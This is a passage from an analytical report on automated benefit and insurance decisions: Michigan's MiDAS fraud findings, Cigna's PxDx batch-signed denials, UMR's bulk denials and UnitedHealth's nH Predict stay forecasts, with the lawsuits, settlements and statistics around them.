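The wage-averaging cases also weaken the agency's statement that most people had been overpaid. In those cases the agency estimated the overpayment and could not confirm it without weekly wages. The statement could still hold for the 43,928 reversals as a whole, because the interim report covers only some of the cases that involved staff.

Another 15% of the reversals followed a conversation with the claimant, which an investigator could have had before the agency made the accusation. A person can add this kind of work to data matching.

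It is also unclear how much the staff examined. The district court found that staff could decide fraud cases using the same logic trees as the program. An examiner who followed the rule that no reply means fraud would reach the same result as MiDAS, but more slowly. CSG had advised the agency against fully automated decisions and proposed that an examiner review each recommendation. Under that proposal, examiners would have needed a manager's approval only when they disagreed with the system, which would have made it easier to agree.

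It can be hard to tell from the agency's records whether a review was real or nominal. The word "batch" in a case log meant that MiDAS had completed a step automatically. In the case of Kristen Mendyk, one of the plaintiffs, an agency witness testified that an examiner had made the fraud findings, but the log showed "batch" beside the last steps, which had taken several seconds. The agency once estimated that only 14.8% of its fraud findings might have been fully automated, whereas the final review classified 64% of the cases it covered as computer-only. The plaintiffs first alleged that staff hardly ever reviewed cases, but later argued only that the review was cursory.

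For comparison, the agency noted that administrative law judges reversed or modified 41% of its decisions outside the MiDAS review in the year ending in September 2016. That is close to the 44% for the referred fraud cases, and it suggests that the agency's decisions often failed on review even after automatic fraud findings had ended. But the 41% covers all kinds of decisions, counts partial changes and includes only decisions that people chose to appeal, often with new facts. Judges upheld the computer's fraud findings much less often, affirming only 8% of those that reached them, according to a state auditor's finding reported by the Associated Press.

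These figures concern accusations, so they do not measure how much fraud MiDAS missed. The agency has since made large errors of the opposite kind, paying claims it should have rejected. According to Bridge Michigan (2024), it paid billions of dollars to fraudsters during the COVID-19 pandemic, and a December 2023 audit found more than $245 million in potentially improper payments to people who were dead, in prison or in nursing homes.

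### How the fault came to light

Lawyers for the accused noticed the problem before the agency acknowledged it. Steve Gray, who ran a legal project for unemployed workers, saw fraud cases jump around the time the agency introduced MiDAS. He called it "robo-fraud", as Michigan Public (2015) reported. The Sugar Law Center helped hundreds of clients and gradually worked out the program's rules from their cases.

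A June 2015 hearing described by Metro Times shows how a fraud finding could be challenged without seeing the software. The agency had demanded more than $11,000 from an information technology specialist, saying she had been working since the beginning of January 2014. She had started on February 14, and remembered the date because she had brought cookies for Valentine's Day. Her lawyer, David Blanchard, showed the judge a spreadsheet in which her earnings for the quarter had been divided by 13. Her employer's representative confirmed having no record of her working before that date, and the judge dismissed the fraud claim.

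The calculation was simple enough to reconstruct from one person's pay, which would have been much harder with a complex statistical model. Even so, the agency kept making automatic fraud findings for 22 months. Each claimant saw only their own case, and the notices did not explain the reasoning. The pattern became visible when many claimants went to the same few lawyers.

Claimants and the Sugar Law Center sued state officials in federal court in April 2015, and the agency stopped making automatic fraud findings that August. In November the Labor Department reported that the agency had violated federal law, in part because it found intentional fraud without having a staff member assess intent. The state was slow to reopen old cases. According to Michigan Public (2016), the governor's office said that state law prevented it from reviewing cases more than a year old. Congressman Sander Levin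 replied that the Labor Department disagreed, and the first review followed at his request.

### Refunds, lawsuits and responsibility

In January 2017 the state reassigned the agency's director to special projects. The following month the agency settled the federal suit. It agreed to seek wage records that it could match to particular weeks, send fraud findings by mail as well as email, and delay collection while an appeal was pending (*Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases*, 2017). The legislature prohibited fraud findings based solely on discrepancies identified by a computer and later cut the 400% penalty to 100%.

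The agency said in August 2017 that it was refunding $20.8 million. Many people received no refund because the agency had not yet collected from them. In the interim report, 13% of the reversed cases led to a refund. The state's fund for penalties and interest had grown from $3.1 million to $102.5 million in four years, according to MIRS News Service, although some of that money came from valid findings.

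Refunds did not compensate for bankruptcies or lost homes, so some claimants also sought damages. The agency demanded $19,910 from Grant Bauserman in December 2014, and he protested on time. It still took his tax refund in June 2015, then declared its findings "null and void" that September and returned the money. Bauserman and other claimants sued the agency in state court, arguing that it had taken their property without proper notice or a chance to be heard.

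Much of the case concerned whether the plaintiffs could sue. An appeals court ruled in 2017 that they had filed too late, and the Michigan Supreme Court reversed that ruling for Bauserman and one other plaintiff in 2019. The agency then argued that the state constitution gave them no right to damages. In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Supreme Court ruled four to three that people could seek damages from the state for this kind of constitutional violation, because no other adequate remedy existed. Two of the three dissenting justices argued that only the legislature could create such a right. The third would have applied an older test and denied damages in this case.

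Three months later, the state agreed to pay $20 million. The Court of Claims gave final approval on January 29, 2024, with payments due by the end of March, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). Approval came more than nine years after Bauserman's first notice. About 3,200 people qualified, an average of $6,250 each before legal fees. The settlement covered only people whose money the agency had taken without giving them a chance to respond. The lawyers had received 9,989 submissions through a website for possible class members, according to WXYZ's *3,000+ Michiganders will finally be reimbursed after wrongfully accused of unemployment fraud*.

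Kohl, who had represented some of the accused, wrote in 2024 that the agency was still collecting from people who had missed the 30-day deadline, including some who never received the notice. The agency treated the findings against these people as final, so they could not get a hearing on whether they had committed fraud.

No individual official had to pay damages in the federal lawsuit over MiDAS. In 2020, the district court refused to let the five claimants represent everyone affected, partly because people's experiences differed so much. In *Cahoo v. SAS Institute* (2023), the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for two agency supervisors because the remaining plaintiffs had not shown a violation of clearly established law.

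Responsibility for the design was also divided. FAST Enterprises wrote the software, but an agency witness testified that the agency alone controlled the rules. CSG had recommended averaging wages when an employer did not respond and the claimant gave no credible figures, but only to establish an overpayment. The agency made the final decisions on policy. Undark found no one in the available court documents who admitted responsibility for creating or approving the system. The news service Gongwer requested internal communications from the period and received fee estimates of many thousands of dollars.

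## Cigna's PxDx: denials signed by doctors in batches

In March 2023, the nonprofit news organization ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on internal documents about PxDx, a system used by the health insurer Cigna. According to the documents, Cigna's doctors used PxDx to refuse more than 300,000 requests for payment over two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

### A list of procedures and diagnoses

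PxDx stands for "procedure-to-diagnosis". A doctor's office sends Cigna a claim with one code for the service and another for the diagnosis. Cigna has a list that pairs certain tests and procedures with the conditions it will cover them for. The software approves the claim if the two codes match a pair on the list and otherwise marks it for denial as not medically necessary. A medical director, a doctor Cigna employs to review claims, then signs the denials in batches. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor told ProPublica.

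In its formal answer to a lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". Most programmers would call it one, but it applies fixed rules, like Michigan's MiDAS, and doesn't predict anything or learn from data. The dispute is mainly about what the doctors did after the software flagged a mismatch.

Alan Muney, a former pediatrician who had helped build a similar system at UnitedHealthcare, developed PxDx after Cigna asked him in 2010 to look for savings. Normally a nurse screened a claim and a medical director reviewed it, which could cost a few hundred dollars per denial, so Cigna found it less expensive to pay for cheap tests than to deny them. PxDx made those claims worth denying because, as Muney told ProPublica, no doctor or nurse reviewed them.

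In 2014 Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list. At the time it paid every claim for the test without review. In an internal presentation, Cigna estimated that the change would lead to more than 17,800 denials a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial. It also predicted "a negative customer experience", but it added the test.

For that test, PxDx replaced automatic payment, not careful human review. Automatic payment probably included some wrongful approvals. The list could correct those, but it could also produce wrongful denials when a patient had a good reason for the test that the diagnosis code didn't show. If Cigna left a legitimate condition off the list, the software would flag every patient who had the test for that condition.

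### One hundred hours for 300,000 denials

At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours, or two and a half working weeks for one doctor. If Cigna's doctors had spent five minutes on each claim, they would have needed 25,000 hours, the work of about 70 doctors working full time for the two months. Muney acknowledged that reviewing each denial by hand would mean hiring many more medical directors.

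A few doctors signed most of the denials. According to ProPublica, Cheryl Dopke rejected 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022. Richard Capek handled more than 80,000 in the same period, and Paul Rossi denied more than 63,000 in two months early that year. At the average speed, Dopke's denials would have taken about 40 hours.

The average leaves room for only a few longer reviews. If the doctors had spent no time at all on 99 of every 100 claims, they would have had two minutes for the remaining one. On these figures, they can't have read a medical record in most cases, so the practice was nominal review.

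The figures come from a spreadsheet Cigna used to track its doctors' output, and former Cigna doctors confirmed to ProPublica that the numbers represented denials. They measure speed, but a fast denial can be correct. ProPublica did not report what share of PxDx denials were wrong, or how many claims the system approved.

Cathy McMorris Rodgers, who chaired a congressional committee that asked Cigna for records, pointed to the company's Medicare Advantage plans, where members appealed about one in five denials of prior authorization and won about 80% of those appeals, according to a follow-up article by ProPublica. But those requests came before treatment and could involve much more expensive care, so their reversal rate is weak evidence about PxDx. The committee also asked how often patients had appealed PxDx denials and won, and that figure would have been more useful.

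Cigna estimated that 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial. At that rate, people would appeal about 15,000 of the 300,000 denials.

Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, had a blood test in 2021 that confirmed he lacked vitamin D. Cigna refused to pay the $350 bill, and Dopke signed the denial letter. Van Terheyden appealed, but a different Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, even though the test was meant to find out whether he had one. An independent reviewer then ruled that the test had been necessary, and Cigna paid. The second Cigna doctor had apparently looked at the records and still reached the wrong answer, so a longer review would not have prevented every mistake.

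### Cigna's reply

Cigna told ProPublica that it created PxDx to "accelerate payment of claims for certain routine screenings" by automatically approving correctly coded claims. It called the description of doctors rejecting claims without examining them "incorrect". It also said that PxDx never prevents treatment, because the review happens after the patient has received the service.

Cigna objected that the article implied the company used PxDx on all claims and kept billions of dollars in savings. It said it passed any savings on to its clients, which include employers that fund their workers' coverage. The company also said that only "a small subset of services" goes through PxDx, according to Hilton's *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims*.

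Cigna's lawyers gave the most detailed defense in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing in which each side summarized its case. They wrote that PxDx sends mismatched claims to medical directors, who look at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the relevant coverage policy and "other basic information submitted with the claim", and can then approve the denial if they agree with it. The lawyers called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but didn't give another. They said doctors could work efficiently because Cigna had already based its coverage policies on scientific evidence.

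According to the same filing, denial letters give the specific reason, the policy and instructions for appealing, and medical directors reverse denials when they receive information that shows the service was necessary. Cigna added that most of its contracts prohibit doctors in its network from billing the patient for a denied service. Under those contracts, the doctor would bear the loss.

The remedy depends on why the codes didn't match. If the doctor's office entered the wrong diagnosis code, it could correct the code and resubmit the claim, since Cigna says it approves correctly coded claims automatically. If the code was right but the list didn't include it for that test, resubmitting would lead to the same denial, so the patient or doctor would have to appeal.

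PxDx may well speed up some payments, but Cigna was already paying all claims for the nerve test without review, so speed doesn't explain why it used PxDx for them. Ron Howrigon, a former Cigna executive, made the same objection to ProPublica: "They were paying all these claims before. Then they weren't." Cigna's list of what its doctors consulted leaves out the patient's medical record, which is close to what the former employees described.

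### Patients who could not tell what had decided their claims

The class action *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna* began in July 2023. Its lead plaintiff, Suzanne Kisting-Leung, had an ultrasound because her doctor suspected a risk of ovarian cancer, and it revealed a cyst. Cigna refused to pay the $198 bill, according to the *Third Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024). By then the case had six plaintiffs. They alleged that Cigna's plans promised that a "Medical Director" would decide medical necessity, but that PxDx decided it instead.

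In *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), Judge Dale Drozd of the US District Court for the Eastern District of California ruled on Cigna's request to dismiss the case. The plaintiffs had made three claims. One sought payment of the denied benefits. Another accused Cigna of breaching its duties under ERISA, the federal law on employers' benefit plans, by not following the plans' terms. The third relied on California's law against unfair competition.

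| Plaintiffs | Denied benefits | Breach of duty | California law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kisting-Leung, Thornhill, Bredlow | Dismissed | Dismissed | Dismissed |
| Rentsch | Dismissed | Allowed | Dismissed as too late |
| Dababneh, Abbas | Dismissed | Allowed | Allowed |

The claim for benefits failed for all six because none had identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment. Kisting-Leung had quoted a Cigna coverage policy that seemed to cover the ultrasound, but the judge held that such a policy is only a guideline for deciding claims, not the plan itself.

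On the breach of duty, Cigna argued that it had kept its promise because doctors used PxDx to issue the denials. Drozd rejected the idea that software could make the decision "so long as a medical director pushes the button". The California claim survived for a similar reason, since state law requires a licensed professional to make denials based on medical necessity. At this stage a judge assumes the plaintiffs' allegations are true, so Drozd did not find that Cigna's doctors had worked this way.

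Kisting-Leung, Cristina Thornhill and Amanda Bredlow lacked standing to pursue either of those claims because the conduct they challenged had not caused their injury. Julie Kessel, a Cigna medical officer, stated that every PxDx denial produces a separate letter to the patient and the provider, and that Cigna had no such letters for these three. They suspected that Cigna often failed to disclose its use of PxDx, but they had no evidence. The judge therefore accepted that PxDx had not decided their insurance claims.

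According to the complaint, a 2016 denial letter to Randall Rentsch mentioned PxDx, but he learned about Cigna's use of the system only from ProPublica's 2023 article. Drozd decided that Rentsch's California claim was too late because the letter had given him enough notice. Cigna later denied sending the letter, though it admitted using PxDx on another of his insurance claims from the same year. Cigna also admitted using PxDx on Abdulhussein Abbas's services from February and April 2023, but not on his CT scan from around May.

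The case is named after Kisting-Leung, although Cigna says PxDx never handled her claim. PxDx did handle van Terheyden's claim, but he had never heard of the system when he received a denial with a doctor's name on it. Patients could read the stated reason for a denial but could not reliably tell whether a doctor had considered their case. Cigna could tell from its files, and its evidence settled the question for three of the six plaintiffs.

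The plaintiffs chose not to amend their complaint. According to a *Joint Stipulation* (2026), by August 2026 only Samantha Dababneh and Rentsch remained as named plaintiffs, and Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. Both sides asked for more time, proposing October 29, 2026 as the deadline for the plaintiffs to ask to represent other patients and March 2027 for the final brief on that question. The existing schedule set the trial for November 30, 2027. A similar class action over PxDx, *Snyder v. The Cigna Group*, is under way in Connecticut.

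### The Labor Department's case against UMR

On July 31, 2023, a week after the Cigna suit began, the US Department of Labor sued UMR, a UnitedHealth subsidiary that processes claims for employers' health plans. The department accused UMR of denying claims in bulk. It said UMR was the country's largest company of its kind and that the case covered at least 2,136 plans.

Part of the case concerned emergency care, for which health plans must apply a "prudent layperson" standard, based on whether an ordinary person with the patient's symptoms would have thought it was an emergency. Someone with chest pain that turns out to be indigestion can meet that standard. The Spokesman-Review's *US Labor Department sues UnitedHealth Group over denied claims* reports that the government alleged UMR instead denied claims based only on diagnosis codes. PxDx also relied on diagnosis codes, but UMR's alleged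 fault was easier to prove, because a code for the final diagnosis can't show how the symptoms seemed to the patient beforehand.

The other part concerned urine drug tests. UMR allegedly denied every claim for these tests from August 2015 to August 2018 without considering medical necessity, according to Becker's *UnitedHealth to pay $20M to settle emergency claims lawsuit from Labor Department*. UMR changed the policy after finding that 98% of the denials from emergency rooms had been overturned on appeal, according to BenefitsPRO's (2023) account of the complaint. The Labor Department also alleged that UMR's notices did not cite the plan provisions behind a denial, the National Law Review reports, which would have made it harder for patients to see that UMR was denying everyone.

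UMR agreed to pay at least $20.25 million. Bloomberg Law's *UnitedHealth Unit Settles With Labor Department for $20 Million* (2025) reports that patients would receive $68.85 for each eligible drug test claim, and up to $103.27 more if they sent documents. UMR also had to reprocess emergency claims and pay a penalty equal to 10% of the total payments. It promised not to use the two protocols again. The court had approved the deal by March 20, 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *UnitedHealth Unit, DOL $20 Million Claim Denial Deal Gets Nod* (2025). The company said the settlement involved processes "no longer in place", according to InsuranceNewsNet's *UnitedHealth paying $20.25M to settle lawsuit alleging improper denial*.

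### Would openly automatic denials be better?

Requiring a doctor's signature did not get Cigna's doctors to examine the claims. It may have made matters worse, because the signature suggested to patients that a doctor had judged their case. If Cigna had told van Terheyden that a computer denied his claim because his diagnosis code was not on its list for vitamin D tests, his doctor could have checked the code or challenged the list. A regulator could have checked every pairing of test and diagnosis code and counted the denials each one caused, and Cigna could not have cited its doctors' judgment to defend a wrong pairing.

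The UMR case gives this argument some support. Because UMR allegedly treated every drug test claim alike, the government could describe the fault in one sentence and seek the same remedy for everyone affected. It obtained a settlement in under two years, while the Cigna plaintiffs were still preparing to seek class status after three years. But the Labor Department had investigated UMR before suing, and settling avoided a trial, so the absence of a doctor's judgment may explain little of the difference in speed. UMR's alleged blanket denials also lasted three years, so even a simple fault can take a long time to correct.

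A legal argument for keeping the requirement is that both surviving legal claims against Cigna depend on a promise or a law that a professional would decide. If the plans and California law had openly allowed software to deny insurance claims, the patients would have had to show that their plans covered the tests, and that legal claim failed for all six.

Requiring a real review also protects patients by making denials expensive. Before PxDx, Cigna paid for many cheap tests because reviewing them cost more than the tests did. Drozd similarly argued that requiring a professional's review probably leads insurers to pay more claims. Openly automatic denials would be easier to audit than PxDx denials but just as cheap to issue.

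A large enough penalty could replace that cost. Suppose, based on Cigna's estimates, that each denial saves $135 and 5% of patients appeal. If every denial were wrong and every appeal succeeded, the insurer or employer would still keep the savings from 19 of every 20 denials. To remove that gain, the penalty for each successful appeal would have to be about $2,600 on top of the original bill. A 10% penalty like UMR's would add only $13.50 per appealed claim if it applied only to those claims.

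## UnitedHealth's nH Predict: a forecast used to end care

Unlike MiDAS and PxDx, which applied rules that people had written, nH Predict makes a statistical prediction. The program, from UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth, estimates how long a patient who has left the hospital will stay in a nursing home for rehabilitation. UnitedHealth, the largest health insurer in the United States, says its staff use the estimate to plan the patient's next stage of care. Patients and their families allege in a federal lawsuit that the company used it to stop paying for care.

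The best-known figure about nH Predict, a 90% error rate, comes from that lawsuit. It is based on appeals, so it does not measure how often the program is wrong. There is better evidence about what managers told staff to do with the forecasts.

### From similar patients to a discharge date

After a stroke or a broken hip, a patient may move from the hospital to a skilled nursing facility, which provides daily nursing or rehabilitation. In July 2019, naviHealth began managing this care for UnitedHealth's Medicare Advantage plans, and a UnitedHealth subsidiary bought naviHealth in May 2020. UnitedHealth renamed it Home & Community Care in 2024, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*.

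The program uses details such as the patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function. It looks for similar people in a database of 6 million past patients, then estimates the patient's medical needs, length of stay and discharge date, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *STAT’s ‘Denied by AI’ series a model of solid investigative journalism* (2024). The program's report also covers how much function the patient may regain, the risk of returning to the hospital and where similar patients went next.

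UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) gives the company's own account of how it decides when to stop covering a nursing facility stay. A care coordinator, such as a nurse or physical therapist, collects records from the facility and checks whether the patient still qualifies for coverage. nH Predict helps the coordinator choose the dates of these checks. The coordinator can extend the stay but can't deny it, and refers doubtful cases to a medical director, who is a physician. If the medical director decides that coverage should end, the patient gets a standard notice, and a detailed explanation follows only if the patient appeals.

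Medicare's test is whether the patient needs daily skilled nursing or rehabilitation that, in practice, only a nursing facility can provide. The length of other patients' stays can help an insurer decide when to apply that test, but not whether the patient meets it.

### An average used as a deadline

Suppose ten similar patients needed 9, 11, 12, 14, 15, 16, 18, 20, 25 and 30 days in a facility. The average is 17 days, so a forecast of 17 is right for the group, although no patient needed exactly 17. The forecast would be useful for booking home care, because the family can change the booking. But if the insurer stopped paying after day 17, four patients would lose a total of 25 days of care, including 13 for the patient who needed 30.

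The medical news site STAT reported that naviHealth pushed its staff toward the second use. According to a news report reproduced by the AI Incident Database, internal documents showed that managers told case managers in 2022 to keep nursing home stays within 3% of the length the program had projected, and narrowed the target to 1% in 2023. Staff who missed the target risked discipline or dismissal. Lynch, a former case manager, told STAT that naviHealth had fired her for missing the target and falling behind on paperwork.

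One percent of a 17-day forecast is about four hours. The target may not have applied to each patient, since the award entry for STAT's *Denied by AI* series describes it as an "overall target". If it applied to an average, a case manager could offset one patient's long stay with another's short one.

Even if the 1% target applies to the average across patients, a case manager could not meet it reliably without changing how long patients stay. Suppose a case manager has 100 patients whose needs vary as much as those of the ten above, and the forecasts are right on average. The standard deviation of the ten stays is 6.2 days, so the average stay for 100 patients would typically differ from the forecast by about 0.62 days, or 3.6%. If every patient left at the right time, the average would be within 1% of the forecast only about one time in five. Raising that to two times in three would take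 about 1,300 patients. A better forecast of the average would not help, because the variation comes from real differences between patients.

The forecast draws on records of past patients' stays, but "length of stay is not some biological variable," Ziad Obermeyer, a physician who studies algorithmic bias, told STAT in a quotation reproduced by the AI Incident Database. He pointed out that some people leave nursing homes because they can't pay or have poor insurance. If their stays are in the database, the program will underestimate how much care similar patients need.

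Using the forecast as a target would also hide this error, because if staff end stays near the predicted date, the stays will match the predictions and the program will look accurate. naviHealth sold its services to other insurers, so the same fault could affect patients at several companies. Five people made similar allegations about Humana's use of nH Predict in *Plaintiffs’ First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2023).

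### UnitedHealth's reply

UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict decides coverage. It says only medical directors deny care, applying Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on the program. It also says coordinators have not used nH Predict for prior authorization since May 2023. KFF Health News' *Feds Rein In Use of Predictive Software That Limits Care* quotes a naviHealth spokesperson, Aaron Albright, as saying that length-of-stay predictions "are estimates only". It also notes that naviHealth boasted on its website of saving insurers money.

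At least one medical director did cite a forecast. The STAT reporters Ross and Herman obtained the records of a patient named Walter. His insurer, Security Health Plan, had hired naviHealth to manage nursing home care. Two days before the denial, a naviHealth medical director cited the predicted stay of 16.6 days when asserting that Walter had recovered enough that he no longer qualified. The director might have reached the same conclusion from the medical records alone, and the insurer was not UnitedHealth. Still, the case is evidence that forecasts can play a part in denials.

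A sample naviHealth report suggests the same conclusion. It ends with a statement that the patient's health plan had received it "for consideration in authorizing care and treatment", according to the Star Tribune's *Lawsuit accuses insurance company of using faulty AI* (2023).

Even if a physician makes every denial, as UnitedHealth says, the forecast could still affect which patients lose coverage. naviHealth has about 1,500 coordinators working on continuing stays and about 122 medical directors. The coordinators choose which cases the directors see, and they use the forecast to help decide when to check each patient. A coordinator who has to meet a length-of-stay target has a reason to refer a patient whose stay has reached the forecast length. UnitedHealth's account would be much more convincing if directors regularly approved stays well past the forecast, but the company's public description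 of the process does not include how often they do.

### The Senate investigation

An October 2024 report by the majority staff of the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations examined how Medicare Advantage insurers handle post-acute care, meaning care after a hospital stay. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) in the lawsuit, the report found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-acute claims more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019.

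The program is only one possible cause of this large increase, because naviHealth brought in its own staff, procedures and targets at the same time. The figure also covers all post-acute care, including rehabilitation hospitals and long-term hospitals as well as nursing facilities. UnitedHealth submitted a sworn declaration that naviHealth does not use nH Predict for those two kinds of hospital, and the court accepted it because the plaintiffs had no evidence against it. Some of the increase may therefore come from decisions made without the program.

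A denial rate also can't show whether the denials were wrong. If an insurer goes from denying 100 of every 1,000 requests to denying 200, the extra 100 could all be wrongful denials, or they could all be requests it used to approve by mistake. Someone has to read the patients' records to find out, as the inspector general's office did for its earlier audit and plans to do for post-hospital care.

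### Where the 90% comes from

In the introduction to their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), the plaintiffs state that UnitedHealth knows its model "has a 90% error rate". As evidence, they allege 46 paragraphs later that internal appeals and federal judges reverse more than 90% of denials. They make this allegation "upon information and belief", a legal phrase for something a party believes but can't yet prove.

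The wording can't be literally right, because the plaintiffs also say that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. If patients appeal 2 of every 1,000 denials, appeals can't reverse more than 2 of them, so the 90% must be a share of the appealed denials. The plaintiffs took the 0.2% from a KFF study of Affordable Care Act marketplace plans, not Medicare Advantage plans. In Medicare Advantage, patients and doctors appeal more than one in ten denials of prior authorization.

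UnitedHealth Group denies the allegation. Its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) adds that the 90% figure appears to come from data on the whole Medicare Advantage market, including other companies' plans.

Even an accurate reversal rate would leave the error rate almost completely open. Suppose an insurer issues 1,000 denials, patients appeal 100 of them, and reviewers overturn 80. If every appeal ruling is correct, 80 of the denials were wrong and 20 were right. The result for the whole 1,000 depends on the 900 that nobody appealed:

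| Share of the 900 unappealed denials that were wrong | Wrong denials, including the 80 overturned | Share of all 1,000 that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80 | 8% |
| 6% | 134 | 13% |
| 50% | 530 | 53% |
| 80% | 800 | 80% |
| 100% | 980 | 98% |

Reporting the 80% reversal rate as the error rate assumes that patients appeal at random, as in the fourth row. People with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, but people recovering from a stroke may be too ill to appeal even a plainly wrong denial. The inspector general's audit of 2019 denials found that 13% of refused authorizations met Medicare's rules. The second row shows that a rate that low can occur alongside an 80% reversal rate.

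An appeal may also succeed because the patient's condition has changed. A reversal doesn't show whether software caused a mistake, since denials by human reviewers can fail on appeal just as often.

### What the Medicare Advantage figures can show

KFF's latest figures cover prior authorization in 2024. The insurance industry critic Wendell Potter (2026) cites the 2023 figures in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*.

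| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Requests decided | nearly 50 million | nearly 53 million |
| Denied | 3.2 million | 4.1 million |
| Share of denials appealed | about 12% | 11.5% |
| Share of appeals reversed, fully or in part | more than 80% | 80.7% |

In 2024, patients and doctors appealed about 470,000 denials, and insurers fully or partly reversed about 380,000. At a minimum, the process caused delay and extra work in those 380,000 cases. The reversals also suggest that appealing is often worthwhile, although someone with a weaker case is less likely to succeed.

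Denials rose by more than a quarter in a year while the reversal rate stayed about the same. Insurers might have become stricter, or doctors might have sent more requests that the rules didn't cover. The figures don't distinguish between these explanations, and they leave out what happened to the roughly 3.6 million denials that nobody appealed in 2024.

These figures also provide almost no evidence about nH Predict. They combine all insurers and all kinds of service, from scans to surgery. They cover prior authorization, but the lawsuit is largely about decisions to end stays that had already begun, which patients appeal to independent organizations that contract with Medicare. If UnitedHealth is right that its coordinators stopped using the program for prior authorization in May 2023, nH Predict played no part in the decisions counted in the 2024 figures.

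To measure the program's effect, a researcher would need a random sample of stays that naviHealth reviewed, with the forecast, the date coverage ended and the medical records for each. Doctors who didn't know the forecast could then judge when each patient stopped needing the facility. A similar sample from before July 2019 would show how often UnitedHealth ended care too early without the program.

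### *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth*

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, broke a leg and an ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and the family then paid for nearly a year of care until Lokken died, according to Potter. Lokken's family and the family of another patient who had died sued in November 2023, and an amended complaint in April 2024 added other plaintiffs. In *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), Judge John Tunheim of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ruled on UnitedHealth's request to dismiss the case.

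Medicare patients normally have to complete four levels of appeal before they can sue, and none of the plaintiffs had done so. Tunheim excused them, partly because patients who lost coverage had to pay for their own care or go without it, and later payment could not undo the harm. The plaintiffs also alleged that UnitedHealth sent a new denial whenever a patient won an appeal, and that it paid the few claims that got close to the last level so that no court could review them. If so, some of the reversals behind the 90% figure may reflect UnitedHealth's wish to avoid court more than the merits of the claims.

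Federal law overrides most state law on Medicare Advantage plans, so Tunheim dismissed five of the plaintiffs' seven claims, including those for insurance bad faith and unfair competition. The two remaining claims are that UnitedHealth broke its contract with members and the related duty to carry out that contract in good faith. In its plan documents, UnitedHealth states that its "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians" make decisions about members' care, and the plaintiffs say it used nH Predict in their place. The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* (2025) reports that the company called the allegations "unfounded" and said that medical directors make the decisions.

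As in the Cigna case, the patients can continue their lawsuit because the insurer promised that people would make the decisions. Relying on that promise also limits what the court will examine. Tunheim clarified in June 2025 that the case covers only breaches of the plan documents. Either side could therefore win whether or not the denials were medically wrong, and the court may never need to calculate an error rate for nH Predict.

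### What UnitedHealth had to hand over

UnitedHealth asked the court to let the two sides first investigate only whether nH Predict had replaced physicians in decisions about nursing facilities. Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins refused in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2025). By February 2026 the company had produced nearly 55,000 pages, but it was withholding much of what the plaintiffs wanted. On March 9, 2026, Elkins decided which of it they could have:

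| UnitedHealth must produce | UnitedHealth can withhold |
|---|---|
| Documents that discuss or analyze nH Predict, including its purpose, design and expected benefits | The data, rules, source code and medical guidelines it is based on |
| Documents about buying naviHealth to handle post-acute claims, and the savings it expected on them | Its overall value, revenue and profits |
| Performance, pay and discipline records for the coordinators and medical directors who make post-acute recommendations | Discipline records for all other naviHealth employees |
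| Documents on government investigations of its use of AI in post-acute claims | Internal investigations of its other algorithms and AI tools |

UnitedHealth also had to name the members of its internal AI Review Board and hand over the board's documents on nH Predict. It had to identify the staff involved in the decisions to end coverage for 300 patients. The company had objected that naming everyone would mean listing thousands of current and former employees.

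Elkins allowed the plaintiffs to see records from as early as 2017, two years before UnitedHealth began using the program, so that they could look for changes in the company's policies, denials and staff incentives. They can use these records to test STAT's report that staff kept to the forecast.

UnitedHealth asked for more time, citing the volume of data and records going back nearly nine years, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29*. In May, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota granted it a second short extension in *Order Granting Defendants' Unopposed Motion for Extension of Time* (2026).

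One measure of damages that the plaintiffs propose in *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026) is the amount members overpaid for their plans. Their theory is that a plan in which software decides is worth less than one in which clinicians do. With this measure, they would not have to prove what each patient lost, but it would compensate members for the price of their insurance rather than for the care they missed.

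In August, UnitedHealth asked to add a defense based on the filed-rate doctrine, which generally stops customers from suing over prices that a company has filed with a regulator. The plaintiffs objected that the request was more than a year late. Elkins allowed the defense on September 1 and moved the plaintiffs' deadline for naming their experts to October 14 (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Minute Entry*, 2026). In its answer three days later, UnitedHealth noted that the court had not approved the case as a class action. The latest major filing listed by Georgetown Law's litigation tracker is a scheduling order from September 18. After almost three years, no court had decided whether UnitedHealth broke its promise.

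### Secrecy and complexity

Outsiders don't know exactly how nH Predict calculates its forecasts, but patients could still learn from seeing them. A patient who knew that the program had predicted 17 days, and that UnitedHealth stopped paying on day 17, would have good reason to ask whether anyone had considered their condition. The plaintiffs allege that patients and doctors who asked for the program's reports were told the information was proprietary. UnitedHealth denies this.

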